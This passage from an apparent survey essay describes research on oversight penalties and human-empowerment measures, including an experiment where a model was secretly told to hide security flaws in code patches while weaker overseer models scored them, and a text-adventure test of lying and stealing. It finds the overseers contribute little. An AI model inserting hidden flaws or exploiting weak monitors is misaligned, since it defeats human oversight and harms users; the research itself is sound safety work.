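One way around this problem is to apply the penalty when a trained system chooses its actions. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, do this with language models. The main agent proposes several actions a and gives each a score U(a). Several overseers, which can be weaker models, then give each action scores q_i(a). The system picks the action with the highest value of

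$$U(a)-\lambda_t\sum_i\big|\,q_i(a)-q_i(a_0)\,\big|,$$

where a₀ is a cautious default action.

This has the same form as AUP's penalty, with overseers' scores in place of Q-values. The scores need not measure ability. For example, an overseer might rate how suspicious a piece of code looks. Whether the past counts therefore depends on what each overseer sees and how it judges what it sees.

The past does affect the penalty through λ. After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ_t, which is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one in the simplest case, and updates λ by the rule

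$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha).$$

Here α is the rate of harm the designers will tolerate and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η at 0.3 and α at 0.05, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to offset one harmful action. Turner's 2018 budget also made earlier actions affect later ones, but it counted every predicted impact and relaxed only at the end of an epoch. The λ rule counts actual harm, and an outstanding success lowers λ no more than any other harmless action.

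Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss will eventually be no higher than α if the default action is always harmless and a high enough λ always makes the system choose it. They tested the method on 300 real programming problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. For each problem, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort, and the low-effort patch was the default. Half the time, the researchers secretly told the model to hide a security flaw in the high-effort patch. Ten overseers, all running the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing it alongside four random files from the project.

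| Method | Patches with a hidden flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the low-effort patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target α = 0.10 | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target α = 0.25 | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the high-effort patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rates of harm are close to the targets, but the overseers seem to contribute little. Choosing the high-effort patch at random 9% of the time, and the low-effort patch otherwise, would also give a harm rate of about 5% and solve about 13.5% of the problems. The tested method solves only two or three more problems out of 300. The rule for λ can hold the rate near its target even with poor overseers, because it reacts to known harm. The test is therefore good evidence that the rule works, but weak evidence that the overseers recognise bad patches.

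In a second test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a text adventure with many opportunities to lie, steal or hurt people. Without a penalty, 21.5% of its choices involved avoidable violations, and its average reward was 54.0. With a target of 15%, the rate fell to 12.7%. The reward was 55.5, but the change in reward was well within the variation between runs. With a target of 5%, the rate fell to 6.2% and the reward to 39.5.

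The method requires feedback after each action on whether that action did harm, although the guarantee still holds if the feedback is somewhat delayed or inaccurate. Overman and Bayati also note that a limit on the long-run rate of harm is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. If an agent learns to be more careful only after its first disaster, that may be too late.

### Measuring people's power

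Some other recent work measures what people can do using empowerment, an information-theoretic measure from 2005 of how much a person's or agent's actions can influence later states. Empowerment doesn't involve goals, so it doesn't count past achievements. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to writing code. It trains an assistant to fill in only the text that a language model can easily predict from what the person has written so far, leaving the important decisions to the person.

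Krakovna and colleagues had pointed out that empowerment can miss side effects, because it can stay the same when one option replaces another. For example, an agent could replace a dish of sushi with a vase without changing its empowerment.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, use goals instead. A goal g is any set of states in which a person would have what they want. The person's capability for that goal is

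$$C_g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g,\\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[C_g(s')] & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

or 0 if the world reaches a final state outside g. The expectation uses a model of how people really behave, including their mistakes. To get the person's power in bits, they raise each capability to a power ζ (they suggest 2), add the results over all possible goals and take the logarithm to base 2. If a person can choose with certainty among eight goals, their power is 3 bits.

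A goal that the person has already achieved counts for 1 as long as the world remains in g. Other goals count for less than 1, because a goal may stop mattering before the person achieves it. The two researchers describe their measure as a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility.

Suppose a caretaker wants the gymnasium robot's lifetime total to be exactly five jumping jacks, and the state includes a counter. Once the robot has done five, the caretaker's capability for this goal is 1. It remains 1 if the robot breaks its legs, and falls to 0 if the robot does a sixth. The measure gives the results Shah wanted in 2018, using only the present state and what can follow it.

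*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, counts a goal only from the next state onward and requires that nobody can achieve the same goal twice. Suppose the goal is for a parcel to land on the floor, and it is certain to land at the next step. Under the 2025 measure, the goal's value is 1 just before the landing and 0 at the moment of landing. Under the 2026 measure with γ at 0.9, it rises from 0.9 to 1. A person's power under the 2025 measure, which the robot is meant to maximise, could therefore fall because they had just got what they wanted. The researchers ruled out repeated achievement so that each value would be a probability they could compare between people.

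Both versions add up a person's power only from the present onward, so a robot gets no credit for having helped somebody yesterday. The 2026 version raises this total to an exponent ρ before averaging over possible futures. Unless ρ is 1, including past power in the total could therefore change which action the robot prefers.

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small grid world where a locked door separated a person from part of the room. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The test is limited evidence for a measure meant to cover whole populations, because it involved only one person in one small room.

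The 2025 version takes account of one kind of past action, the robot's commitments. If the robot has promised to respond to a button in a certain way, the state records the promise, and the robot can take only actions that keep it. The person can then rely on that response when planning, so the earlier promise increases what they can do now.
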